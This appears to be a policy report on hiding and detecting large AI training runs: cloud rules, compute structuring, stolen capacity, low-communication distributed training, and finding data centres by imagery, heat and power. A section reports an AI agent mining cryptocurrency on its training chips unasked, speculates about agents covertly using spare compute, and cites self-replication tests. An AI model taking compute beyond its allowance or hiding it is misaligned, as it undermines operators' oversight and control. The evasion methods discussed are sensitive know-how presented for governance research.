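*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for recommendation systems. This exemption may be hard to police, because the same chips can rank videos one day and train a language model the next, and an owner who rents out bare machines can't easily tell which they are doing. The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of data centres linked to work as one, so ten unconnected operators could each stay under it while serving the same customer, and none of them would know the total.

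Congress has not settled whether BIS may regulate remote access directly. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that power, and the House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reports. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), the sponsors of the Senate version argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model on US chips from abroad. The November rule instead regulates the chips' end use, and its drafters may have hoped to avoid the problem this way. Morrison Foerster still calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data-centre deals contestable.

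The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service. IAPS points out that a company barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform, and it recommends covering managed platforms too. The House text seems to extend to software as a service, which could let BIS control access to American AI models as well as chips. The House bill had still not become law when ABC News published *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) in mid-November.

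### Splitting a job among providers

Rules that start at a compute threshold give developers a reason to stay below it. Banks have long faced the same problem, called structuring, with customers who split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), a paper for the AAAI conference on AI, examines the equivalent for cloud computing. A developer might run a job in stages with different providers, run parts of it with several at once, or disguise training as another kind of work.

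The paper relies on records that providers mostly have already. Providers know which machines a customer reserved and for how long, and they hold the customer's billing details and internet addresses. They can also measure the traffic between machines, the data going in and out of the cluster, and the electricity used. They do not normally look at the customer's code or data, and the proposed method does not require them to.

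The detection method works in two steps. The first compares each job with limits on three quantities: the total number of operations the rented chips could have performed, their speed in operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over only one or two counts as potential training. The second step groups a customer's suspicious jobs and adds them up if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough, someone inspects the customer.

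Suppose the legal threshold is 10^26 operations. Seferis and Fist suggest screening individual jobs at 10^24, so that a developer would have to cut a threshold-sized run into more than a hundred pieces to keep each piece below the screen. The speed limit closes off that option too. It is set so low that a customer staying under it would need at least three years to finish a frontier model, by which time the model would be obsolete. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so the limit would be

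10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 s) ≈ 10^18 operations per second,

or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed. That is close to the 760 H100s at which the new BIS rule begins, although the two limits have different purposes.

The argument that disguise won't help is fairly convincing, because the real computation still has to happen and adding fake activity to a training job can only raise the measured totals. The argument about jobs run in parallel is weaker. Ordinary training exchanges data about as large as the model after every step, which would be conspicuous between two providers. But experiments in distributed training, which runs across chips at several sites joined by long-distance links, have cut that traffic about 500-fold for models of up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave enough traffic to notice at frontier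 scale, but they accept that their method fails if the sites hardly need to communicate.

Seferis and Fist did not test a detector on real or simulated cloud records, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. So nobody knows the method's detection rate or how often it would flag an innocent customer. False alarms could be very common. A thousand H100s at full speed reach 10^24 operations in less than twelve days, and a company that only runs a popular chatbot would exceed that limit every month. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs, assuming that only a few companies can afford jobs this big. That assumption looks doubtful for jobs on 1,000 chips, given a world stock of perhaps 40 million H100e.

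A more basic difficulty is that the second step adds up the jobs of one customer, so it can't connect two jobs unless the providers recognise that the same organisation is behind both. Two front companies with separate accounts would look like two customers. The thresholds also need regular revision, because better training methods have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. A developer who modifies an openly published model, for example to remove its safeguards, may need too little compute to reach any reasonable threshold.

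### Stolen capacity

Thieves have mostly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. In mining, each machine can make its huge number of guesses alone, so almost any mixture of hardware will work. Training a large model on the same machines would be much harder, because they would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections, which are slow.

One of the largest documented mining networks, Smominru, had infected more than 526,000 Windows computers by early 2018, according to the security company Proofpoint. An ordinary computer's main processor can perform perhaps 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, so the whole network would have had the raw speed of about 50 to 500 H100s.

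A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. In 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled one called 911 S5, which had used more than 19 million internet addresses since 2014. The operator had far fewer than 19 million computers available at any one time, because one computer can use many addresses over eight years and the infected machines were never all online together. The botnet's computing power was therefore far below the 1,900 to 19,000 H100s that 19 million computers would match on the same assumption. The operator sold the computers' internet connections, which let other criminals hide where they were, and did not sell their computing power.

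Cloud accounts are more useful to a thief because they can provide real AI chips on fast networks. In December 2024 Charles Parks, of Nebraska, pleaded guilty to wire fraud after obtaining about $3.5 million of cloud services that he never paid for and using them to mine almost $1 million of cryptocurrency. At an assumed $2.50 per hour each, about 650 H100s could be rented for 90 days with $3.5 million. Other thieves use stolen accounts to run finished AI models. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who did this with stolen passwords, and calculated that it could cost the account holder more than $46,000 a day.

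| Capacity | Documented scale | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Smominru | 526,000 computers | 50–500 H100s |
| 911 S5 | 19 million internet addresses | 1,900–19,000 H100s as an unrealistic maximum |
| Parks fraud | $3.5 million of cloud services | 650 H100s for 90 days |
| SpaceXAI | 1.44 million AI chips | At least 1.4 million H100s, if none is slower than an H100 |

The last row gives the total that SpaceXAI is approaching, as reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). The most generous estimate for Smominru is less than 0.04% of that total. The practical gap is even wider because a model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit in an ordinary computer's memory. A botnet could run many copies of a small, openly published model, which might be enough for fraud or spam, but it is not a plausible way to train a frontier model.

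Fraud on the scale of the Parks case could train a modest AI model, but only while the provider failed to notice the unpaid bill. At that scale, 650 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a fifth of the EU threshold. To match a cluster of 10,000 H100s, a thief would need about $54 million of unpaid cloud services in three months. A provider would very likely ask about a bill that large.

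### AI systems that take compute without permission

An AI system can misuse the computing power it already runs on, without breaking into anything. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers about training an AI agent called ROME, describes one case. The company's cloud firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, which the researchers at first took for an ordinary break-in. They traced it to the agent, which had mined cryptocurrency on some of the AI chips assigned to its training, without being asked to. The researchers regarded the behaviour as a side effect of training by trial and error, in which an agent tries many actions and repeats those that lead to reward.

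The case shows that an agent can do this, but not that it had any longer-term plan for the capacity. The owner found out through network traffic that did not belong in a training job. Mining has to communicate with the outside world, but an agent that used spare chips for work inside the same cluster might leave only a discrepancy between the jobs people had scheduled and the chips that were busy. One per cent of Colossus 2 is about 11,000 H100e, so at the largest sites a small discrepancy could be a lot of compute.

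Getting compute from a stranger is harder for an AI system, or was until recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves to new machines. The best could set up rented cloud servers but struggled to pass the providers' identity checks. Those models are far weaker than today's, so the result is weak evidence of whether the same checks would stop a current system.

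### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must find out who their customers are and whether their transactions make sense. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed similar know-your-customer checks for American cloud companies whose foreign customers train AI models, but Shah and Feldman call the proposal "effectively dead". Some Chinese buyers face a stricter duty than those cloud companies do. Under a January 2026 rule that allows certain chips into China with a licence, the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, 2026). The November rule also requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News.

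Checking a customer's name and payment card will stop a careless fraudster but won't reveal a Chinese parent company behind a Singaporean subsidiary, so the trade lawyer Scott Wise (2026) advises companies to trace each customer's ultimate owners, wherever the customer operates. Identity checks do little against hijacked accounts, because those accounts belong to people the provider has approved. Providers have a better chance of catching hijackings by noticing a sudden change in use. But noticing isn't always enough. Parks's providers asked him about his unusual data use and unpaid bills, and prosecutors say he deflected the questions.

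Checks on how customers use computing power reveal more about them than checks on who they are. Even if a provider reads no code, its records show when a developer started a large training run and how big it is, which competitors would like to know. Seferis and Fist suggest reporting each customer under an identifier instead of a legal name. These reports can expose a job split across providers only if every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer, so a central body has to hold the list of real names and protect it.

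The cost to trade is harder to estimate. Writing about the House bill, Crowell (2026) notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power is not an export. Checks on ultimate ownership will delay legitimate customers, and some may move to providers outside US influence. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

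Even a careful provider can check only its own part of a job. If a developer divides a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP equally among ten providers, each one sees 3 × 10^25 FLOP, well below a legal threshold of 10^26. The providers can see the total only if they combine their records.

Gaps in coverage also weaken deterrence more than the average detection rate would suggest. Suppose that an unreported training run is worth V to a developer, the penalty for getting caught is F, and the chance of getting caught is p. Evasion stops being worthwhile when p is greater than V ÷ (V + F). If the penalty equals the value of the run, p must exceed 50%. Now suppose that nine out of ten providers would detect the run 90% of the time, and the other would detect it only 5% of the time. The average is 81.5%, well above 50%, but a developer who knows which provider is lax will use that one and face only a 5% chance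 of getting caught.

Sharing information has helped in at least one case. In January 2023 a cloud company told Europol, the EU's police agency, about compromised customer accounts, and a year later Ukrainian police arrested a man suspected of using them to mine about $2 million of cryptocurrency. American law does not yet make such reports routine. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill would help mainly with providers that already want to know what their customers are doing.

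## Network capacity and training across many sites

A developer who divides a training run among several sites still has to combine the results, and the data passing between the sites might reveal the run. Ordinary training needs very fast links, which used to be a serious obstacle to hiding a large run by splitting it up. Distributed training has reduced that obstacle, and researchers have now trained fairly large models over internet connections, though these runs were much smaller than the biggest ones.

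### What the chips exchange

In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. At each step, every site computes a gradient, a list with one adjustment for each of the model's parameters. The sites average their gradients and apply the result to every copy, so they all begin the next step with identical models. Larger models have longer gradients, so the sites must exchange more data at each step.

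Within a site, developers usually split the model itself among chips as well. Those chips pass small intermediate results back and forth many times in each step, so even a short delay adds up. For exchanges between sites, the time needed is roughly

delay + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth),

where the delay is how long a signal takes to arrive and the bandwidth is how much data the link carries per second.

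One copy of a model with 72 billion parameters, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, is 144 GB, or about 1.15 × 10^12 bits. Sending it takes about 3 seconds at 400 Gbps, a common speed inside modern data centres, and about 3.2 hours at 100 Mbps, an ordinary broadband speed. Distance adds little to these times. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so even 4,800 km adds only 24 milliseconds. Doubling the bandwidth of the 100 Mbps link would save 1.6 hours, far more than removing a delay of even a tenth of a second.

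Training takes many steps, and exchanging a full gradient after each one would take far too long over broadband. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the roughly 235,000 exchanges for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at 60 Mbps.

### Exchanging less data, less often

The main way to reduce traffic between sites is to let each one train alone for many steps. Each site then sends the difference between its current copy of the model and the copy it started from, and the sites average these differences. DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, works this way. The researchers found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic about 500-fold compared with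 exchanging after every step.

Developers can also make each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes. A site can save the small changes it leaves out and add them to its next update. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends different parts of the model at different times while the chips keep computing, which spreads out the traffic and lowers the peak speed the link needs.

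Some evidence suggests that training also tolerates poor links. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fibre and found that 5 bits per number were enough on a small task. Missing 2% of the exchanges made no clear difference, whereas engineers normally design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time. But the simulated model had only 22,000 parameters, and a trial with a 70-million-parameter language model covered only early training, so it is unclear how far this applies to large models.

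When sites train separately, their copies of the model drift in different directions, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduces effective compute by the same factor, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site. Nobody has tried training across that many sites. The penalty may shrink for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which low-communication methods improved with model size and, in some settings, beat ordinary data parallelism.

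*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) combined such results in a simulation and found that spreading training over many sites costs severalfold more but does not by itself keep a developer below existing thresholds. The simulation relies on experiments with at most 16 model copies and 16 billion parameters, so the exact penalty for a frontier-sized run is very uncertain.

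### The record so far

Google has done the most visible work on linking its own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that the company trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Data centres can often get that much bandwidth from existing connections. In a simulation with eight data centres, the paper's method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism.

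Earlier versions of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that fails can rejoin later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. The method also worked on a mixture of two generations of Google's chips, so a covert developer would not need a uniform set of chips.

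Other groups have trained models over the public internet with computers belonging to many people. The largest published run of this kind produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. The run began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, an update from the model's developers. According to the paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips, trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At least 70 took part over the whole run, joining and leaving as they liked.

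Each round of Covenant-72B's training consisted of 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run, took about 8 minutes per exchange for a model one-seventh the size. Covenant-72B's participants trained alone for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their updates 146-fold, so each one uploaded about 1/4,400 as much data as if it had sent a full 32-bit gradient after every step.

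The paper gives the participants' connection speeds as no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. A compressed update is about 2 GB, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others, or up to 38 GB in all. That would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second, but the paper reports 70 seconds. The reported time roughly fits if the speeds were actually in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger. Participants would then have been downloading at about 4 Gbps, which is normal for a data centre but well above ordinary home broadband.

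Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Meta's Llama 2 70B, trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6%. However, Llama 2 dates from 2023, and other models trained over the internet have done worse. An early version of Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

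In a more recent run, described in *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model, Pluralis-8B, over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines. The contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards at home or at work. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. There are also designs for larger models, such as *DiLoCoX* (2025), which is intended for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

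### The gap to the frontier

A common estimate of training compute is 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token. For Covenant-72B this gives

6 × (72.7 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table applies the same formula to the other internet runs and compares them with xAI's Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate.

| Training run | Parameters | Training compute | Share of Grok 4 |
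|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.01% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.005% |
| Grok 4 | Undisclosed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100% |

The gap between Covenant-72B and today's best models is probably wider than a thousandfold, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and frontier training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest runs now use around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-size runs a month. At that rate, it could match Covenant-72B's total computation in about 45 minutes.

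It isn't clear that internet training is catching up with the frontier. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, which would close a thousandfold gap in roughly five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had some 15 months earlier, which is growth of about fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier.

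Epoch AI thinks larger training runs over the internet are technically feasible, and mainly doubts that their organisers can gather enough chips this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, whose computers at their peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's training run. The difficulty of gathering chips matters less for covert compute, because a state or a large company would supply its own and could run the same methods on better hardware and faster links than volunteers have. But the 90-day run on 10,000 H100s calculated earlier comes to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times the compute used for Covenant-72B, and nobody has published an internet run that large.

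### Linking very large sites

Companies also spread training over several sites because no single place has enough electricity. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes both examples and considers how far this approach could scale.

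The study describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States, drawing 10 GW in total and joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Together they train a model with 72 trillion parameters for about 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP. Unlike the internet runs, they exchange gradients after every step. Each step takes about 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI limits the exchange to under 250 milliseconds so that it lengthens the run by at most 5%. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the fibre. A 16-bit gradient for the whole model is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, and sending it takes about another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable.

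The network would cost about $410 million, of which $290 million is for laying the fibre and $120 million is for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips about $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2%. The design is hypothetical, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power. It also has little relevance to concealment, because even the smallest site would draw 300 MW, at least twice as much as a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

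### What a link costs and who knows about it

Smaller networks can use existing capacity. The table shows how long each kind of link takes to send the same 144 GB. The prices are only rough guides, except for the fibre price.

| Link | Example speed | Time to send 144 GB | Cost | Who has records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 20 Mbps upload | 16 hours | Hundreds of dollars a month | Satellite operator, sometimes a radio licensing authority |
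| Ordinary broadband | 57 Mbps upload, the US average | 5.6 hours | About $100 a month | Internet provider |
| Leased line | 100 Gbps | 12 seconds | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars a month | Telecoms carrier, building owner |
| Private fibre | 51 Tbps per pair of fibres | 0.02 seconds | About $60,000 per km to lay | Permit offices, landowners, contractors |

These costs would not deter anyone who can afford the chips. A 100 Gbps line at $20,000 a month costs $60,000 for three months, or 0.02% of the $340 million that 10,000 H100s cost at their release price. Laying 100 km of new private fibre would cost about $6 million, which is less than 2% of the cost of the chips.

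Links between sites differ widely in what an investigator can find. New fibre needs permission from landowners and road authorities, and a route across state lines needs permits from several governments. Crews then spend months digging, often beside major highways. Leased lines and leased "dark" fibre (spare strands that the customer lights with its own equipment) use cable already in the ground, so the main evidence is a contract and the carrier's record of both ends of the circuit. A broadband account looks like millions of others. A satellite operator generally knows roughly where each terminal is, and others may be able to detect the terminal's radio signals.

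Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even if each data centre were small enough to hide, connecting them would take huge amounts of fibre and construction work that would be easy to track. That is right for a network like the one Epoch AI imagined, with gradients crossing it every few seconds. It is less convincing for low-communication training, since Google's four-region run needed only 2 to 5 Gbps. A trillion-parameter model might need about 80 times as much, or up to about 400 Gbps, if the requirement grows in proportion to size. A carrier could provide that over existing fibre, but relatively few customers lease so much, so an authority with access to carriers' records could look at who they are.

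### Why traffic is weak evidence

An internet provider can see how much data a customer sends, when and to which addresses, but encryption usually hides the contents. Large transfers between distant sites are also common, because companies copy databases and backups between data centres and video services move large files. AI companies also train across sites for legitimate reasons, so even strong evidence of distributed training would not show that a run was forbidden or unreported.

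The volume of traffic can also be unremarkable. Judging by the compressed size of the updates, a Covenant-72B participant would have averaged about 240 Mbps down and 13 Mbps up over a whole round. The average American fixed connection can carry 310 Mbps down and 57 Mbps up, according to Speedtest figures that Rahman cites. Seferis and Fist argued that even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave enough to notice at frontier scale. Covenant-72B's participants cut their uploads by more than a thousandfold, but each one's downloads fell much less because it needed everyone else's updates.

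False alarms make broad monitoring less useful. A very accurate system that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 connections would still raise 10,000 false alarms if it watched 100 million. If a covert run used 100 sites and the system caught 90 of them, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, and investigators would have to visit or question thousands of innocent customers. Rahman rates traffic monitoring by internet providers as having very low effectiveness against both states and private groups. Capping everyone's bandwidth would do more to slow private groups, but Rahman advises against it because it would burden the whole public.

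Traffic data is more useful to someone who also knows what the machines are supposed to be doing, as Alibaba's researchers did when they found their agent mining cryptocurrency. Cloud providers have a similar advantage because their records cover chip use as well as traffic. An investigator who has found one suspicious site can also use its connection records to look for others.

Chips are better to track because better compression doesn't reduce the number a developer needs, and spreading a run across sites increases it. If a distributed run needed three times as much hardware, a developer who could have used 10,000 H100s would need 30,000, at a cost of about $1 billion, plus space and electricity for them all. Each purchase could leave a record in a chip registry, and each extra site needs staff who might become whistleblowers. Rahman considers a registry that also verifies chips' locations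 highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states.

This advantage is smaller for chips already in circulation. Most of them have no built-in way to verify their location, and a registry started now would have incomplete records of who owns them. Because distributed training can mix chip generations, a developer could add old, unregistered chips to newer ones that the authorities know about. The authorities would then underestimate the size of the training run, and this problem would last as long as the older chips remained worth running.

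## Finding data centres from their buildings, heat and power use

Unregistered chips still need a building, electricity and a way to release heat. Outsiders can look for all three without the owner's help, partly by satellite. How well this works depends mainly on the site's size and whether anyone has tried to hide it. Most of the evidence so far comes from sites that nobody was hiding.

### Construction

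A large data centre usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and the work is visible from above for much of that time. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages that satellite images show: crews clear the site, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with pixels 10 metres wide, show cleared land and new buildings, but distinguishing pieces of equipment requires commercial images with pixels half a metre wide or less.

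Such images can contradict what an owner announces. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, an Emirati company, said that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre at Ajman were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was nearing completion only in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. Epoch AI learns of most data centres from news, company announcements, databases and social media, then uses images to locate and measure them, according to its *Methodology*. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts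 can find even very large data centres from images alone, because many of the buildings look too generic.

By 3 December 2026, this approach had raised Epoch AI's estimated coverage of the world's AI compute to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. That is a good result for a search based mostly on public sources, but a covert builder would leave far fewer press reports and permits to start from.

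### Cooling equipment

From above, the main hall of a data centre looks much like a warehouse: large, flat-roofed and pale. But around its edges are cooling equipment, a substation and rows of backup generators, rather than lorries and loading bays. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because its size depends on how much power the chips use. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that the group estimates a site's power from its cooling, then uses that figure to estimate its computing capacity and cost.

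Analysts first have to identify the type of equipment. Cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water, appear as blocks with a few very large fans. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of a unit predict fairly well how much heat the unit can remove. It then calculates

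IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where IT power is what the computing equipment draws and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, gives the peak power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's site in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permit implies

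144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW,

which is almost the same.

The last step is to divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. Suppose a site has 20 MW of IT power. Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, and Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other equipment, so the site could hold about 13,800 H100s. If it holds B200s instead, whose eight-chip servers need about 14.3 kW, it could hold only about 9,800 chips, but they would be equal to 22,000 to 25,000 H100e. The analyst therefore needs to know which chips are inside, which can't be seen in images. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. This works for Google or Microsoft, but if the owner is unknown, the analyst has no purchase history to consult.

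The power estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI thinks 80% of them fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, although Epoch AI had tuned the model using some of the same data. Mistaking one type of equipment for another causes larger errors. When the researchers first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Several independent sources make such mistakes easier to catch. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

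Some large data centres have no obvious outdoor cooling, so an investigator can't yet rule out a building because none is visible. Amazon's standard building has no visible fans, but it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Amazon isn't trying to deceive anyone, and Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

### Substations and generators

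A data centre of any size needs a substation to bring high-voltage power down to a level its equipment can use. In the United States, substations are typically grey open lots full of metal frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates, they are often inside buildings, and only the cables may be visible from outside. A substation's size gives a rough idea of its capacity. At SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, one substation looked about as large as another with a planned capacity of 150 MW, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred a similar capacity. This matched the local utility's announcement that it was building a substation to supply another 150 MW.

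Backup generators usually stand in rows beside the hall. They burn diesel, so American operators normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

Gas turbines are larger and have round exhaust stacks. The company that ran Colossus, then called xAI, had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Local people complained, and the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that regulators had by then approved. The location of Colossus was already public, so the photographs only had to show a breach of its permits. Using turbines to find an unknown data centre would be harder, because factories and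 power stations have them too.

### Heat

An ordinary photograph shows that a site has chillers but not whether they are running. Thermal cameras measure infrared light, which warm surfaces give off more strongly, so their images can show whether a data centre is working or empty. Scher and Thiergart also suggest checking how much a building's temperature changes over the day. A data centre's may change less than its neighbours', because its chips run and need cooling day and night.

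Until recently, civilian thermal satellites were too coarse to resolve a small data centre. Each Landsat 8 thermal pixel is about 100 metres across and covers about 10,000 square metres, while a building for 10,000 H100e may cover only 2,000. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, so the same building would fill about 160 of them. This resolution is fine enough to distinguish the chillers on the roof from the transformers in the yard.

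SatVu's best-known example is an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says the image shows which chillers, transformers and electrical yards are active and which are idle. SatVu probably took it in 2023, before its first satellite failed. The replacement, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that the new satellite photographed a Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude.

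Much of what is publicly known about these high-resolution thermal images comes from the company that sells them. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) tells investors that they can use the images to see a data centre start up days or weeks before its owner announces it, in any weather. The timing is plausible, but thick cloud blocks infrared light. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to be useful, but leaves the study of data centres in thermal images to future research. Nobody seems to have published a test of how many AI sites such images would reveal.

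Thermal satellites are also limited by their coverage. Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so photographing the contiguous United States once would take about 500,000 scenes. HotSat-2 is the first of two satellites that SatVu planned to launch in 2026, and the company eventually wants eight. For now, thermal satellites are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Epoch AI similarly uses thermal cameras on drones to find out when a known data centre has started operating.

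### Steady electricity demand

Most businesses use more electricity during the day than at night. A cluster training a model runs around the clock, so its demand is unusually flat. Engineers measure this with the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a training cluster.

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examines sites with as few as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one draft treaty would leave unregistered. Each chip draws about 1 kW, including its share of the server, and cooling adds roughly 60%, so the site needs about 26 kW. An average American household uses 1.2 kW, so a home using more than 20 times that would stand out immediately. Parshall therefore concentrates on commercial and industrial customers.

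About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, but few have flat demand. Among buildings averaging over 50 kW, Parshall found a typical monthly load factor above 0.9 in only 6 of 796 buildings with real meter readings, and in almost none of the 492,000 in a national computer model. If the metered buildings were representative, which is doubtful because they weren't chosen at random, the country would have about 3,700 such buildings, few enough for an authority to check.

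Koopmanschap and Barten are much more pessimistic. They conclude that a site of 100 H100e cannot be identified from power records, because its 100 kW would disappear among millions of medium-sized customers. They differ from Parshall largely in how much weight they put on the shape of demand, for which Parshall has actual meter data. However, Parshall's method assumes that the utility cooperates and that its readings are trustworthy, and neither would be true if a foreign government were hiding its own site.

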